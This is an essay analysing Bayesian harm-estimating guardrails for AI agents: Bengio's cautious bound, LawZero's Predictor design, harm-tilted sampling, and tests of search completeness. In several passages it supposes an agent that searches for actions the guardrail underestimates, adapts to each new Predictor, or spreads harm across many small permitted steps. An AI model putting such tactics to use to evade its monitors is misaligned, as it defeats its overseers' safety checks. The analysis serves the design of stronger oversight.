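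Training the guardrail might introduce a similar bias. The Guaranteed Safe AI seminars' announcement of Bengio's talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, includes the question of whether the optimization used to train the posterior estimate could create loopholes that make the estimate too optimistic about harm. For example, developers might train several guardrails and deploy the one that blocks the fewest actions. They would then tend to select a guardrail that underestimates harm, even if no single training run was biased towards optimism.

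In his February essay, Bengio proposes using the same estimated posterior both to choose actions and to reject unsafe ones. A hypothesis missing from one use is then missing from the other, so the agent could not deliberately exploit a danger that the guardrail had missed. It could still choose the solvent by accident, if losing Theory 3 made the solvent look like the best option. This protection does not apply when the guardrail supervises a separate agent with its own knowledge.

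### LawZero's 2026 guardrail

Bengio and colleagues describe a different design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a July 2026 paper from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded. Their network, the Predictor, estimates the posterior probability that the answer to a question about the world is yes. Before the system releases an output, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases it and if the system abstains. The guardrail withholds the output if releasing it, rather than abstaining, would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more.

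This α is a limit on the increase in harm and is unrelated to the α that defines the credible set, so we call it the trigger.

The Predictor approximates a probability that already averages over theories by their posterior weights, so the guardrail compares this estimate with a threshold instead of searching for a worst theory. *AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a wider system of controls around such a Predictor, likewise describes a deployment layer that compares the Predictor's estimates with predefined safety thresholds.

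In the solvent example, the posterior average probability of harm is 0.0279. Suppose that leaving the pipes alone has a harm probability of 0.001 under every theory. Using the solvent then multiplies the odds of harm by about 29, an increase of 3.4 in log-odds. A trigger of 2.3, a tenfold increase in the odds, would block the solvent even if the network lost Theory 3, because the increase would then be 3.0. But if leaving the pipes alone had a harm probability of 0.01, using the solvent would raise the log-odds by only 1.0, and the guardrail would allow it even though its harm probability under Theory 3 is still 0.9.

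Averaging harm probabilities over the posterior makes the guardrail much less sensitive to approximation error. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an error of ε in the posterior, measured in total variation, changes the average by at most ε.

The average can still bound the harm under the true theory if the limit is strict enough. The average includes the true theory's predicted harm multiplied by its weight, so that harm is at most the average divided by the weight. With equal priors and 95 per cent confidence, keeping the true harm below 0.1 requires an average below 0.0017, and the estimate's error must also be smaller than that. For a true theory of 20 bits at 99 per cent confidence, the average would have to be below about 10⁻⁹. Using the average avoids the search, but a guarantee about the true theory still requires extremely accurate estimates.

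For difficult questions, the LawZero design adds a second component, the Explainer, which proposes small sets of intermediate statements that might explain the answer. The Predictor evaluates whether these statements are true, and the system averages the resulting answers. This can make the estimate more accurate, but it is still an estimate of the posterior average, and a few randomly drawn explanations may all omit a rare danger.

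### Epistemic caution and safety margins

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to have a property they call epistemic caution, which limits how often the network's estimate is confident when the exact posterior is not. For a chosen level ρ between 0 and 1, the network fails on a query if its estimate is below ρ/2 while the exact probability is above ρ. With ρ = 0.02, for example, it fails if its estimate is below 0.01 and the exact probability is above 0.02. The definition treats probabilities near 1 in the same way. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, at every level ρ, the share of deployment queries on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

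In every failure, the estimate is wrong by more than ρ/2. The paper assumes that errors of any fixed size become arbitrarily rare as training continues, so failures do too. Epistemic caution therefore follows from the assumption that training converges to the posterior on the queries the system receives. The proof gives no reason to expect that convergence and no rate for it.

A network can lose Theory 3 without violating epistemic caution. When it does, its estimate on the solvent query falls from 0.0279 to 0.0191, which is about two thirds of the exact value. An underestimate counts as a failure at some level ρ only if it is less than half the exact value, so this prediction does not count as overconfident, even though the true harm probability is 0.9 if Theory 3 is correct.

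The property also concerns how often failures occur, so it can hold even if some exist. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory failing when an experiment tests conditions nobody had examined. For safety-critical uses, they suggest more conservatism, such as wider confidence intervals.

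An agent can make these rare queries common. The definition uses the distribution of queries the system actually receives, which in principle includes those an agent selects, but it holds this distribution fixed during training. If an agent adapts to each new version of the Predictor, the distribution changes as the Predictor improves, and failures might not become rarer.

Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin to allow for the remaining error. If a guardrail's estimate is within η of the exact posterior probability, an estimate below 0.1 − η guarantees that the exact value is below 0.1. They allow the error to exceed η with a small probability, which should shrink as computation increases.

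Losing Theory 3 changes the posterior average by only 0.0088, so a margin of 0.01 would cover the difference between the network's estimate and the exact average. That margin is far too small to cover the difference between the exact average, 0.0279, and the harm probability of 0.9 under Theory 3.

Developers would also have to set the margin in the right units. The proposed margin is a difference in probability, but the guardrail triggers on a difference in log-odds, which is much more sensitive to small errors when the probability is near zero. If the exact harm probability is 0.011 and the estimate is 0.001, the error in probability is only 0.01, but the estimated odds are too low by a factor of 11. That is an error of 2.4 in log-odds, enough to hide a tenfold increase in the odds of harm.

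Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable and the data are finite. They reply that their accuracy guarantees hold only with enough data and computation. Until then, the guardrail has to control missed harms with a conservative trigger and a margin for approximation error, and should abstain when uncertainty is large. This is sensible when the network's uncertainty estimate is reliable. A missing mode makes the estimate less reliable, because a network that has missed a theory that disagrees with the others will usually underestimate its uncertainty.

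They leave the size of the approximation error to future work. They mention that a separate estimator of the error in the predicted deployment risk could be used to make the guardrail stricter when the error is likely to be large.

### Safety from coordinated errors

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* addresses the worry that training might produce an optimistic bias. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with always abstaining. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most

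C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of networks with similar loss. C limits how much training can increase that share within a group.

The argument that R is small concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for those users to be seriously harmed. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, then only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000 errors. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

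A rule meant to keep C small forbids any training signal that depends on the consequences of deploying the Predictor. It also forbids developers from choosing the trained version whose deployment gives the results they prefer. Training then does not directly favour Predictors that underestimate harm, though it might still favour them by accident.

A missing theory could cause such an accident, because it can produce many errors at once. Suppose the network has lost the theory that a certain kind of message gradually makes users more vulnerable. It may then underestimate the harm of every such message, so the 10,000 errors would have a single cause. According to an appendix, the argument for a small R weakens if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Dropping an improbable theory may be such an error, since it barely increases the loss under the usual training objectives.

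The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior rather than by the true theory. If the posterior gives too little weight to the theory that predicts harm, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can still allow a harmful action. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

Even a perfect Predictor could allow serious harm through many small steps. The trigger applies to one output at a time, and outputs that each pass may still be dangerous together. Suppose harm initially has a probability of one in a million, and each output multiplies its odds by 1.1. If the effects combine, 100 outputs raise the probability to about 1.4 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that the exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, keeps the total increase in risk acceptable. They suggest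 dividing a fixed risk budget among the outputs, but leave the details to later work. The cautious bound has the same limitation because it covers each action separately. If 200 permitted actions each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 87 per cent.

The paper does not cover harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. A Predictor that allows the solvent because limited training left out Theory 3 would be making such a mistake. The paper also leaves out adversarial queries and the safety of agents built around the Predictor, so the theorem does not limit the harm from an agent that searches for actions the guardrail misjudges.

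## Can sampling be steered toward harmful hypotheses?

A guardrail can also search more selectively. Random draws from the posterior don't depend on the proposed action, so the action is harmless under most of the sampled theories. In his February 2024 essay, Bengio suggests sampling hypotheses assuming the action was taken and harm followed. Accident investigators reason similarly, starting from the damage and asking what could have caused it.

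### Conditioning on harm

Let x again be the context, including the proposed action, and assume that the proposal is not itself evidence about which theory is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of theory i given that harm occurs is

P(i | H = 1, x, D) = P(i | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τᵢ, D) / Σⱼ P(j | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τⱼ, D).

The numerator is posterior weight times predicted harm, so the most probable theory under this harm-tilted distribution is the one needed for Proposition 3.3. The denominator is the posterior average harm probability. In the three-theory example, dividing the products 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.009 by 0.0279 gives tilted weights of 0.03, 0.65 and 0.32.

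A program that could sample exactly from this distribution would need 8 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding Theory 3, compared with 298 draws from the posterior. To reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100 million, the program would need 48 draws instead of about 1,830.

The tilt also increases the penalty on a network for omitting Theory 3. Dropping the theory adds 0.010 nats to the reverse KL on the posterior and 0.39 on the tilted target. If the network keeps the theory at a weight of 10⁻⁶, the forward KL is 0.082 nats on the posterior and 3.8 on the tilted target. Training on the tilted target therefore penalizes dropping a theory according to both its posterior weight and the harm it predicts.

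Tilting multiplies a theory's share of the draws by its predicted harm divided by the average predicted harm under the posterior. For Theory 3, that factor is 0.9/0.0279, or about 32. The next table applies tilting to a theory with a weight of 10⁻⁸ and a predicted harm of 0.9. Plain sampling would take about 300 million draws to find this theory.

| Posterior average harm | Theory's share of tilted draws | Draws for a 95% chance of finding it |
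|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 3.3 million |
| 0.0001 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | about 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.009 | about 330 |

Tilting helps most when almost every plausible theory predicts that the action is safe. If the action also carries an ordinary risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of a minor leak, most of the tilted draws will be theories about the leak. A guardrail meant to prevent deaths should therefore tilt by the probability of deaths rather than the probability of any harm.

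These figures count draws from the tilted distribution, and the program still needs a way to produce those draws. It could draw theories from the posterior and keep each one with a probability equal to its predicted harm. The theories it kept would follow the tilted distribution exactly, but it would need 100 posterior draws on average to get Theory 3 once. To save computation, the sampler has to take harm into account while building a theory.

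### Approximating for a decision

Statisticians had already argued that an approximation should depend on what it will be used for. The textbook procedure is to compute the posterior, then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011), Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani pointed out that separating these steps can lead to bad decisions when the posterior is approximate.

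Their example is a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical temperature. Shutting the plant down has a moderate cost, while running it above the critical temperature causes a meltdown. The Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL misses the small peak. The one with the lowest forward KL is broader but still underestimates the probability of overheating, so it leads to the wrong decision. A third Gaussian, chosen for the decision it produces, describes the temperature poorly but leads to the same action as the exact posterior.

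Their algorithm approximates the posterior multiplied by the utility of the current decision, chooses the best decision for that approximation, and repeats. Utility is a constant minus the loss, so multiplying by it tilts the approximation towards outcomes in which the current decision does well, whereas a guardrail has to search for outcomes in which it does badly.

Suppose the loss from blocking the solvent is a fiftieth of the loss from the harm. Under the exact posterior, blocking is the better choice, because its expected loss is 0.02, compared with 0.0279 for allowing the solvent. But if the algorithm starts by allowing the solvent, and the constant is only slightly above the largest loss, the tilt removes most of the weight from the harmful outcomes and the algorithm keeps allowing it. A guardrail based on the idea should tilt by loss instead.

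Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 small synthetic classification problems, scoring decisions from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (the worst). When one kind of error was weighted about five times as heavily as the other, calibration improved the score of a standard approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. At a ratio of 20, it barely changed the score (0.1891 and 0.1890). Expectation propagation, which does not use the loss but approximates this posterior better, scored 0.0033. In these tests, taking the loss into account did not make up for a poor approximation.

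The two approaches can be combined, as *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) does. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) uses a mild calibration, treating it as fine-tuning, so the approximation stays almost as accurate on the posterior as a whole. Mild calibration would suit a system that uses one posterior both to choose actions and to check them, but a guardrail that only has to find dangerous theories can use much stronger calibration.

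### Training on the tilted target

Developers can train a GFlowNet on the tilted target by multiplying its usual reward, the prior times the likelihood, by the predicted harm. The network also needs the proposed action as an input, because the harm depends on it. In the solvent example, the rewards of 90, 9 and 1 become 0.09, 1.8 and 0.9. A correctly trained network would then choose "yes, it reacts" with probability 0.97 instead of 0.1, and would follow it with "nearly always" a third of the time. The training losses and exploration methods for GFlowNets also work with this reward.

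Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019), in *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, trained tilted samplers by a different method. They wanted the average of a known function over a posterior. If the function is never negative, the best distribution to sample from is the posterior multiplied by the function, and a single draw from it gives the exact average. For example, if the draw is Theory 2, dividing its product of 0.018 by its tilted weight of 0.645 gives 0.0279. Theory 3 gives the same result, 0.009/0.323 = 0.0279.

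To train such a sampler for a guardrail, the program would simulate theories and data as in ordinary forward-KL training and choose an action for each pair. It would then adjust the network q to reduce

−P(H = 1 | x, τᵢ, D) × log q(i | D, x),

averaged over many simulations. Predicted harm weights each example, so simulations in which the theory predicts little harm contribute almost nothing. Goliński and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the simulated theories in proportion to prior probability times the function. If the average harm under the prior were 0.001, a theory that predicts a harm of 0.9 would appear 900 times as often. The program can do this selection once, before training the network.

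One test of the method was to estimate the probability that a Gaussian variable lies far out in its tail. Ordinary amortized inference, which samples from the approximate posterior, typically got no samples in the tail even when it drew many, so it estimated the probability as exactly zero. In one dimension, the best possible estimator of the usual kind, which uses the same draws for the average and for the normalizing constant, needed about 1,000 times as many samples as the new method to reach the same accuracy. In five dimensions, the new method still did better than the other trained samplers but no longer beat the best possible estimator of the usual kind.

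They also simulated a decision about an invasive cancer treatment based on two noisy measurements of a tumour. With two samples from each of its samplers, the new method was as accurate as the ordinary method with about 10,000. Both experiments measured the error in an average, so they do not show how often a tilted sampler would find the worst theory. But the tail experiment did reproduce the failure that matters for a guardrail, in which a sampler misses every harmful case and the estimated risk is zero.

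A trained sampler also depends on which actions it was trained on. Goliński and colleagues train one network to handle a whole family of functions, but they note that developers must choose how often each function appears in training, and that this choice strongly affects performance. In a guardrail, each action has its own function, and an agent may propose actions that were rare or absent in training.

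LawZero's 2026 design might provide another way to sample from the tilted distribution. Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that accepts statements as context for a question. A developer could state as context that the factory used the solvent and harm followed, then ask for the probability that the solvent reacts with the residue. The correct answer is 0.97, compared with 0.10 when the context does not mention harm. The Explainer, which proposes statements relevant to a question, could then suggest possible causes of the harm.

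### Looking ahead from unfinished theories

A program can correct an ordinary sampler as it builds each theory, instead of training a sampler to produce whole theories from the tilted distribution. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) does this by applying sequential Monte Carlo to sentences that a language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time. A learned "twist function" scores each unfinished sentence by how promising its possible endings are, so the program can abandon low-scoring sentences early and copy high-scoring ones.

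The ideal twist for an unfinished theory is the average harm predicted by its possible completions, weighted by their probability. Suppose we sample the first choice, about the solvent, for each of 100 particles. On average, 90 get "no", which has a twist of 0.001, and 10 get "yes", which has a twist of 0.27. Resampling in proportion to the twist leaves about 97 particles with "yes". After the second choice and another correction, about 32 of the 100 particles are copies of Theory 3, which matches its tilted weight.

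Computing the ideal twist requires summing over every completion, so the program has to learn an approximation. If that approximation gives "yes" a twist of 0.0001, only about one particle in 100 continues along that branch. More particles can in principle compensate for a bad twist, but a search with a limited number of them may discard the dangerous theory before the theory is complete.

### Finding the most harmful plausible theory

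Theory 2 is the most probable theory under the harm-tilted distribution, but the cautious bound at α = 0.005 depends on Theory 3. The product rule and the credible-set rule therefore need different searches.

Lowering the temperature, which raises every product to a power above 1, helps the program find the largest one. If the program uses a high power from the start, it can get stuck near the first good theory it finds. In annealing, the program starts with a low power so that it can move easily between theories, then gradually raises the power. Bengio and colleagues suggest both annealing and a fixed low temperature, and note that annealing has a long history in optimization. *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration* (2025) applies a related method, which computes integrals along a path of intermediate distributions, to problems where the function of interest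 is known in advance.

To find the largest harm instead, the program can first exclude theories with a weight below α and then sample the rest in proportion to

P(i | D) × exp(s × P(H = 1 | x, τᵢ, D)),

where s sets the strength of the tilt. At s = 0 this is the posterior restricted to plausible theories. As s increases, the draws concentrate on the plausible theories that predict the most harm. The table compares the two approaches in the solvent example, where all three theories pass the filter at α = 0.005.

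| Draws in proportion to | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Weight × harm | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| (Weight × harm)² | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| (Weight × harm)¹⁰ | almost 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Weight × exp(5 × harm) | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Weight × exp(10 × harm) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Lowering the temperature eventually makes Theory 3 rarer than it was under the posterior. A guardrail that computed the cautious bound with a low-temperature product search would usually report 0.2 instead of 0.9.

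The smaller α is, the larger the strength s of the exponential tilt must be. Suppose the worst plausible theory predicts a harm probability at least g higher than any other theory does. Before tilting, its weight is at least α and the other weights sum to at most 1, so it receives at least half the draws once s reaches log(1/α)/g. For α = 10⁻⁸ and g = 0.5, this threshold is about 37.

A tilt this strong is useless without the filter. Suppose some theories below the threshold predict disaster with certainty and have a combined weight of 10⁻⁶. At s = 37, they would together receive about 4,000 times as many draws as a plausible theory with a weight of 10⁻⁸ and a predicted harm of 0.9. Nearly every draw would be an implausible theory that the guardrail would have to reject.

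A strict filter can also make the search harder, because programs often move between theories by changing one part at a time, and the only route between two plausible theories may pass through implausible ones. The program could instead gradually reduce the score of theories below α during the search, and apply the strict test only to the theories it reports.

### Searching in stages

A guardrail that only has to allow or block an action can check whether any plausible theory predicts harm above the limit, without finding the exact maximum. Such theories may have a tiny combined weight, so finding them is like the problem engineers face when they simulate rare failures.

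Engineers use a method called splitting to reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The program draws theories from the posterior, discards those below a modest level of harm, and copies the rest. It then makes random changes to the copies, accepting or rejecting each change so that the copies still follow the posterior among theories above that level. It repeats these steps at higher levels until it reaches the limit.

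With a limit of 0.3 in the solvent example, the first level could be 0.1. Of 100 posterior draws, about 10 are Theory 2 or 3. The program copies these until it has 100 again, then makes random changes, such as swapping "sometimes" for "nearly always". After enough changes, about 10 of the 100 are Theory 3, compared with one in the original draws. If every stage keeps the most harmful tenth, eight stages reach theories with a combined weight of 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 theories per stage, the program handles about 8,000 theories, plus the random changes, instead of 300 million.

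Splitting works when moderately harmful theories lead to severely harmful ones. Theory 2 is a useful intermediate step because it differs from Theory 3 in one choice. But if a rare impurity makes an otherwise harmless solvent toxic, the harmless variants all predict about the same low harm. The earlier stages therefore cannot favor the variants closest to the dangerous one.

The cross-entropy method adjusts the sampler. The program draws a batch of theories, selects the most harmful of the plausible ones, and changes the sampler's probabilities to make similar theories more common. Suppose it draws 1,000 theories about the solvent and selects the most harmful tenth, which are all "yes" theories. It then raises the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 1. The next batch contains about 100 copies of Theory 3, and selecting these raises the probability of "nearly always" to 1 as well, so after two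 rounds the sampler produces Theory 3 every time.

But the sampler can no longer produce any theory that starts with "no". If one of those theories predicted an explosion but was missing from the first batch, the program has excluded it. Changing the probabilities only part of the way in each round reduces this risk. The collapse is harmless if the sampler settles on a plausible theory above the limit, since one is enough to block the action, but it is dangerous if the sampler settles on a theory just below the limit while a worse one remains undiscovered.

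### Do people search this way?

People may use a form of tilted sampling when they imagine what could go wrong. In *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) propose that people simulate each outcome in proportion to its probability times its extremity. They use Russian roulette to show why this would be efficient. A person who simulated outcomes by probability alone would need 51 simulations to have a 99.99 per cent chance of imagining death at least once. If death is rated a billion times as important as the thrill of playing, one tilted simulation is enough. For a one-in-a-million disaster, they calculate that simulating by probability alone takes almost 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of including it.

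To test the idea, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, they found that the more extreme an event was, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across events. The correlation fits the theory but does not show that people sample in this particular way.

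Other experiments suggest that people's bias toward extreme outcomes is too weak to offset their neglect of rare dangers. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned about gambles from experience gave too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to rare ones, and the effect of rarity was considerably larger. They may have underweighted rare outcomes because they relied on small samples that did not contain them.

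Oversampling can also distort an estimate if nobody corrects for it. Participants in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* sampled rare outcomes disproportionately often when the distribution was skewed, which biased the averages they experienced. A guardrail's estimate would be biased in a similar way if it treated the frequency of dangerous theories among its tilted draws as their probability. In the solvent example, about 97 per cent of the tilted draws are theories on which the solvent reacts, but those theories have a posterior weight of 0.10. The cautious bound avoids this error because it uses each theory's predicted harm and posterior weight, regardless of how often the sampler draws it.

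### When the search is steered wrongly

Tilting cannot restore a theory that the underlying sampler never produces. If a network never produces Theory 3, tilting its output gives Theory 2 a share of 95 per cent and Theory 1 the rest. If the network gives Theory 3 a weight of 10⁻⁶, tilting by harm reduces the draws needed to find it from about three million to about 64,000, still far more than the 8 needed when Theory 3 has its correct weight.

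The search should therefore score each candidate by its prior times its likelihood times its predicted harm, not by the network's estimate of the candidate's weight. Theory 3 then gets its full score as soon as it is proposed, whether by the network, a random change to another theory or a chemist. For a trained sampler, this means training directly on the tilted target instead of multiplying an existing posterior by harm. The sampler still needs exploration to encounter Theory 3 during training.

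Errors in the harm predictions can make a steered search worse than plain sampling. Suppose Theory 3 predicts a harm of 0.9, but the program estimates it as 0.001. Theory 3's share of the tilted draws falls to about 0.05 per cent, and finding it takes about 5,700 draws, compared with 298 without the tilt. This could happen if the program uses a fast neural network to estimate harm during the search and runs a slower, more accurate calculation only on the theories it finds. The accurate calculation can't correct the error if the search never produces Theory 3.

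The program can limit the effect of a wrong harm estimate by taking half its draws from the posterior and half from the tilted distribution. Finding Theory 3 then takes 17 draws if the harm estimate is correct and about 570 if it is wrong, compared with 8 and 5,700 from the tilted distribution alone. However wrong the harm estimates are, the mixture needs at most about twice as many draws as sampling from the posterior alone. This only works if the posterior sampler still produces Theory 3.

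The search can also exaggerate the danger, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose the program examines 1,000 plausible theories that all predict a harm of 0.01, and its estimates of the log-odds have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate would typically be about 0.2. With a million theories it would be about 0.57, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate worse. This is the reverse of the earlier case, where an agent tries many actions until the guardrail underestimates the harm of one of them.

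Such errors make the guardrail more cautious, so they do not make the bound unsafe by themselves. But if the guardrail blocks almost everything, its developers will be under pressure to raise the limit or enlarge α, and either change could admit real dangers. A better response is to recalculate the harm for the theories that triggered the alarm. If the errors come from random simulation, a fresh estimate will usually be close to 0.01. Rerunning a neural network repeats the same error, so in that case the harm must be recalculated with a different method, such as a detailed simulation of the chemistry.

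Rechecking only the theories with estimates above the limit would correct overestimates but not underestimates. With a limit of 0.1 and the same random errors, the first estimate for a theory that predicts exactly 0.1 has an even chance of falling below the limit. The program could recheck every theory with an estimate above 0.015, which is two standard deviations below the limit in log-odds. It would then miss that theory only about 2 per cent of the time. But it would also have to recheck about a third of the harmless theories, which would take considerable computation.

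### Spending more computation on doubtful actions

A guardrail can't run its longest search on every action, but it can reserve that search for a small share of them. If it gives every action a short search and then gives 1 per cent of them a search 1,000 times as long, the average computation per action is only about 11 times that of the short search. Bengio suggests that a system could even continue training its network on a difficult case before deciding.

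The program then has to choose which actions to search for longer. It has good reason to continue if it has found a theory just below the limit, or if it was still finding more harmful plausible theories when its budget ran out. Bayes' rule gives another test. The probability that the solvent reacts times the probability of harm if it reacts must equal the probability of harm times the probability of a reaction given harm. In the example, both products are 0.027. If a network's answers make the products differ, at least one answer is wrong.

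But a network that has lost Theory 3 completely can pass this test. Both products fall to 0.018, so they still agree. The search keeps returning Theory 2 with a harm of 0.2, which is below a limit of 0.3, so nothing suggests that the program should continue. A rule that adds computation only when the network appears uncertain would therefore fail when the missing theory matters most.

The budget should also depend on how much damage the action could do if the network were wrong. Releasing a new chemical into a factory might justify a long search even when every theory found so far predicts little harm, while changing the wording of a report might not. The guardrail could also run long searches on some randomly chosen actions that look safe, so that an agent could not avoid scrutiny by learning which ones do. Long searches should use different starting points and sources of theories, because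 running the same collapsed sampler 1,000 times longer may only produce more copies of Theory 2.

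## How could one show that no worse plausible hypothesis was missed?

When a search finds no dangerous theory, the guardrail needs a test of whether the search went far enough. Bengio and colleagues do not give one, but one follows from the result behind their cautious bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δP(i*). If the program has examined theories that together hold more than 1 − δP(i*) of the posterior weight, the unexamined theories together hold less than δP(i*). The true theory can be among them only if its own weight has fallen below δP(i*). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the program has examined the true theory, and the highest harm it found is at least the true harm.

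In the three-theory example with equal priors, Theories 1 and 2 hold 0.99 of the weight. For 95 per cent confidence, the program must examine theories that hold more than 0.983 of the weight, so it can stop after those two and report a bound of 0.2. For 99 per cent confidence, the threshold is 0.9967, so it must also examine Theory 3, which raises the bound to 0.9.

The rule holds however the program chose which theories to examine, even if it steered the search toward harm. It also holds when some theories are duplicates. If ten equivalent programs split Theory 3's weight, they also split its prior, and leaving all ten unexamined still leaves 0.01 of the weight unexamined.

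But the rule can require more than the credible set does. Suppose a million theories have a weight of 10⁻¹² each. Each is far too improbable to matter at a threshold of 10⁻⁸, but together they hold 10⁻⁶ of the weight, so a program that must cover all but 10⁻⁸ would have to examine most of them.

### What the unexamined weight can bound

Let ε be the posterior weight of the theories the program has not examined. Together, these theories add at most ε to the posterior average. After the program examines Theories 1 and 2, the partial average is 0.0189, so the full average is at most 0.0289. The exact figure is 0.0279.

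The worst case has no such correction, because a single unexamined theory could hold all of ε and predict certain disaster. For example, adding 0.01 to the bound of 0.2 would still leave it below Theory 3's harm of 0.9. The estimate of the average improves steadily as ε shrinks, but there is no guarantee about the true theory until ε falls below δP(i*), which was about 10⁻⁸ for the 20-bit theory at 99 per cent confidence.

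### The total is unknown

To apply the rule, the program must determine what share of the weight it has examined. It can add up the prior times the likelihood for the theories it found, but it must divide that sum by P(D), the total over all theories, also called the evidence.

Suppose the three theories have scores of 90, 9 and 1, where a score is the prior times the likelihood in arbitrary units. A program that has found only the first two has a sum of 99. If it also estimates the total from those two, it gets 99 again and wrongly reports that it has examined everything. Underestimating the total makes the search look more complete than it is, so the rule needs an upper bound on the evidence.

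Sampling usually errs in the unsafe direction, by underestimating the evidence. Suppose one theory has a prior of 10⁻⁶ but explains the data so well that it has 99 per cent of the posterior. A program that draws 1,000 theories from the prior and averages their likelihoods will miss this theory 99.9 per cent of the time, and its estimate will then be about a hundredth of the true evidence. In the remaining runs the estimate is nearly 1,000 times too high, which makes the method correct on average.

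Annealed importance sampling reduces this problem by moving from the prior to the posterior in small steps. It raises the likelihood to a power that grows from 0 to 1, randomly changes each sampled theory as the power grows, and keeps a running weight whose average equals the evidence. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that the logarithm of such an estimate exceeds the true log evidence by more than b nats with probability below e⁻ᵇ. The probability of overestimating by more than 3 nats is therefore below 5 per cent, but the estimate can fall short by any amount. They add that a lower bound only requires finding regions with high posterior weight, whereas an upper bound requires showing that no further weight exists.

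### Running the sampler backwards

Bidirectional Monte Carlo gets an upper bound on the evidence, P(D), by running the same steps in reverse, from the posterior to the prior. The reverse run estimates 1/P(D), so it tends to overestimate the evidence. The true value then probably lies between the forward and reverse estimates.

The reverse run has to start from an exact posterior sample, which is normally unavailable but can be obtained with simulated data. If a program draws a theory from the prior and generates data from that theory, the theory is an exact sample from the posterior given those data. For real data, Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound.

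In *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) showed that the average gap between the two estimates is also an upper bound on the sampler's error, measured as the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the samples and the posterior. To apply the check to real data, they fit the model's hyperparameters to those data, simulate new data from the fitted model, measure the gap there, and check that the algorithm behaves similarly on both datasets. This can expose a bad sampler, but the guarantee covers only the simulated data.

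Even on simulated data, the check is too coarse for the stopping rule. The 2015 paper treats estimates within 1 nat of each other as close, which they are for comparing statistical models. But if the evidence is off by 1 nat, a search that appears complete may have covered only 37 per cent of the posterior. The rule requires a precision of about 0.017 nats in the three-theory example at 95 per cent confidence, and about 10⁻⁸ nats for the 20-bit theory.

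The two estimates can also agree while missing the same theory. Suppose a theory has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and a posterior weight of 0.01, and the random changes never reach it from any other theory. In 99 out of 100 simulations that produce this posterior, the exact sample is some other theory, and both estimates can come to about 99 per cent of the true evidence. In the remaining one, the exact sample is the missed theory, the reverse estimate is about 10,000 times too high, and the gap between the estimates reveals the problem. A developer would need about 300 such simulations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that gap.

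### Calibration and coverage tests

Other tests use simulated data to check the posterior without estimating the evidence. In simulation-based calibration, the program draws a true theory from the prior, uses that theory to simulate data, and then draws, say, 100 samples from the trained network's posterior given those data. It ranks the true theory among the samples by some quantity, such as the harm each predicts for a given action. If the network's posterior is exact, every rank occurs about equally often over many simulations.

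For a guardrail, it makes sense to rank the true theory against the sampled ones by how much harm each predicts. With 100 samples and no ties, the true theory should predict more harm than all of them in about 1 per cent of simulations. If the network has dropped harmful theories that are true in another 1 per cent of simulations, this share roughly doubles. Running 1,000 simulations would probably reveal that increase, but would not detect the loss of theories that are true once in a million simulations.

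In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) applied the test to four neural methods that infer gravity and air resistance from the time a feather takes to fall. With 1,000 simulations, the test rejected three of the methods at the 1 per cent level. One of the rejected methods gave the true values a higher average log density than the method that passed (1.55 compared with 0.90), so it was closer to the exact posterior by forward KL. Passing means only that the test detected no error in the quantity used for the ranking.

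A coverage test measures how often a credible region contains the true parameters. If a network reports 95 per cent credible regions, they should contain the true parameters in about 95 per cent of simulations. A lower figure means that the network is overconfident and rules out too many parameter values.

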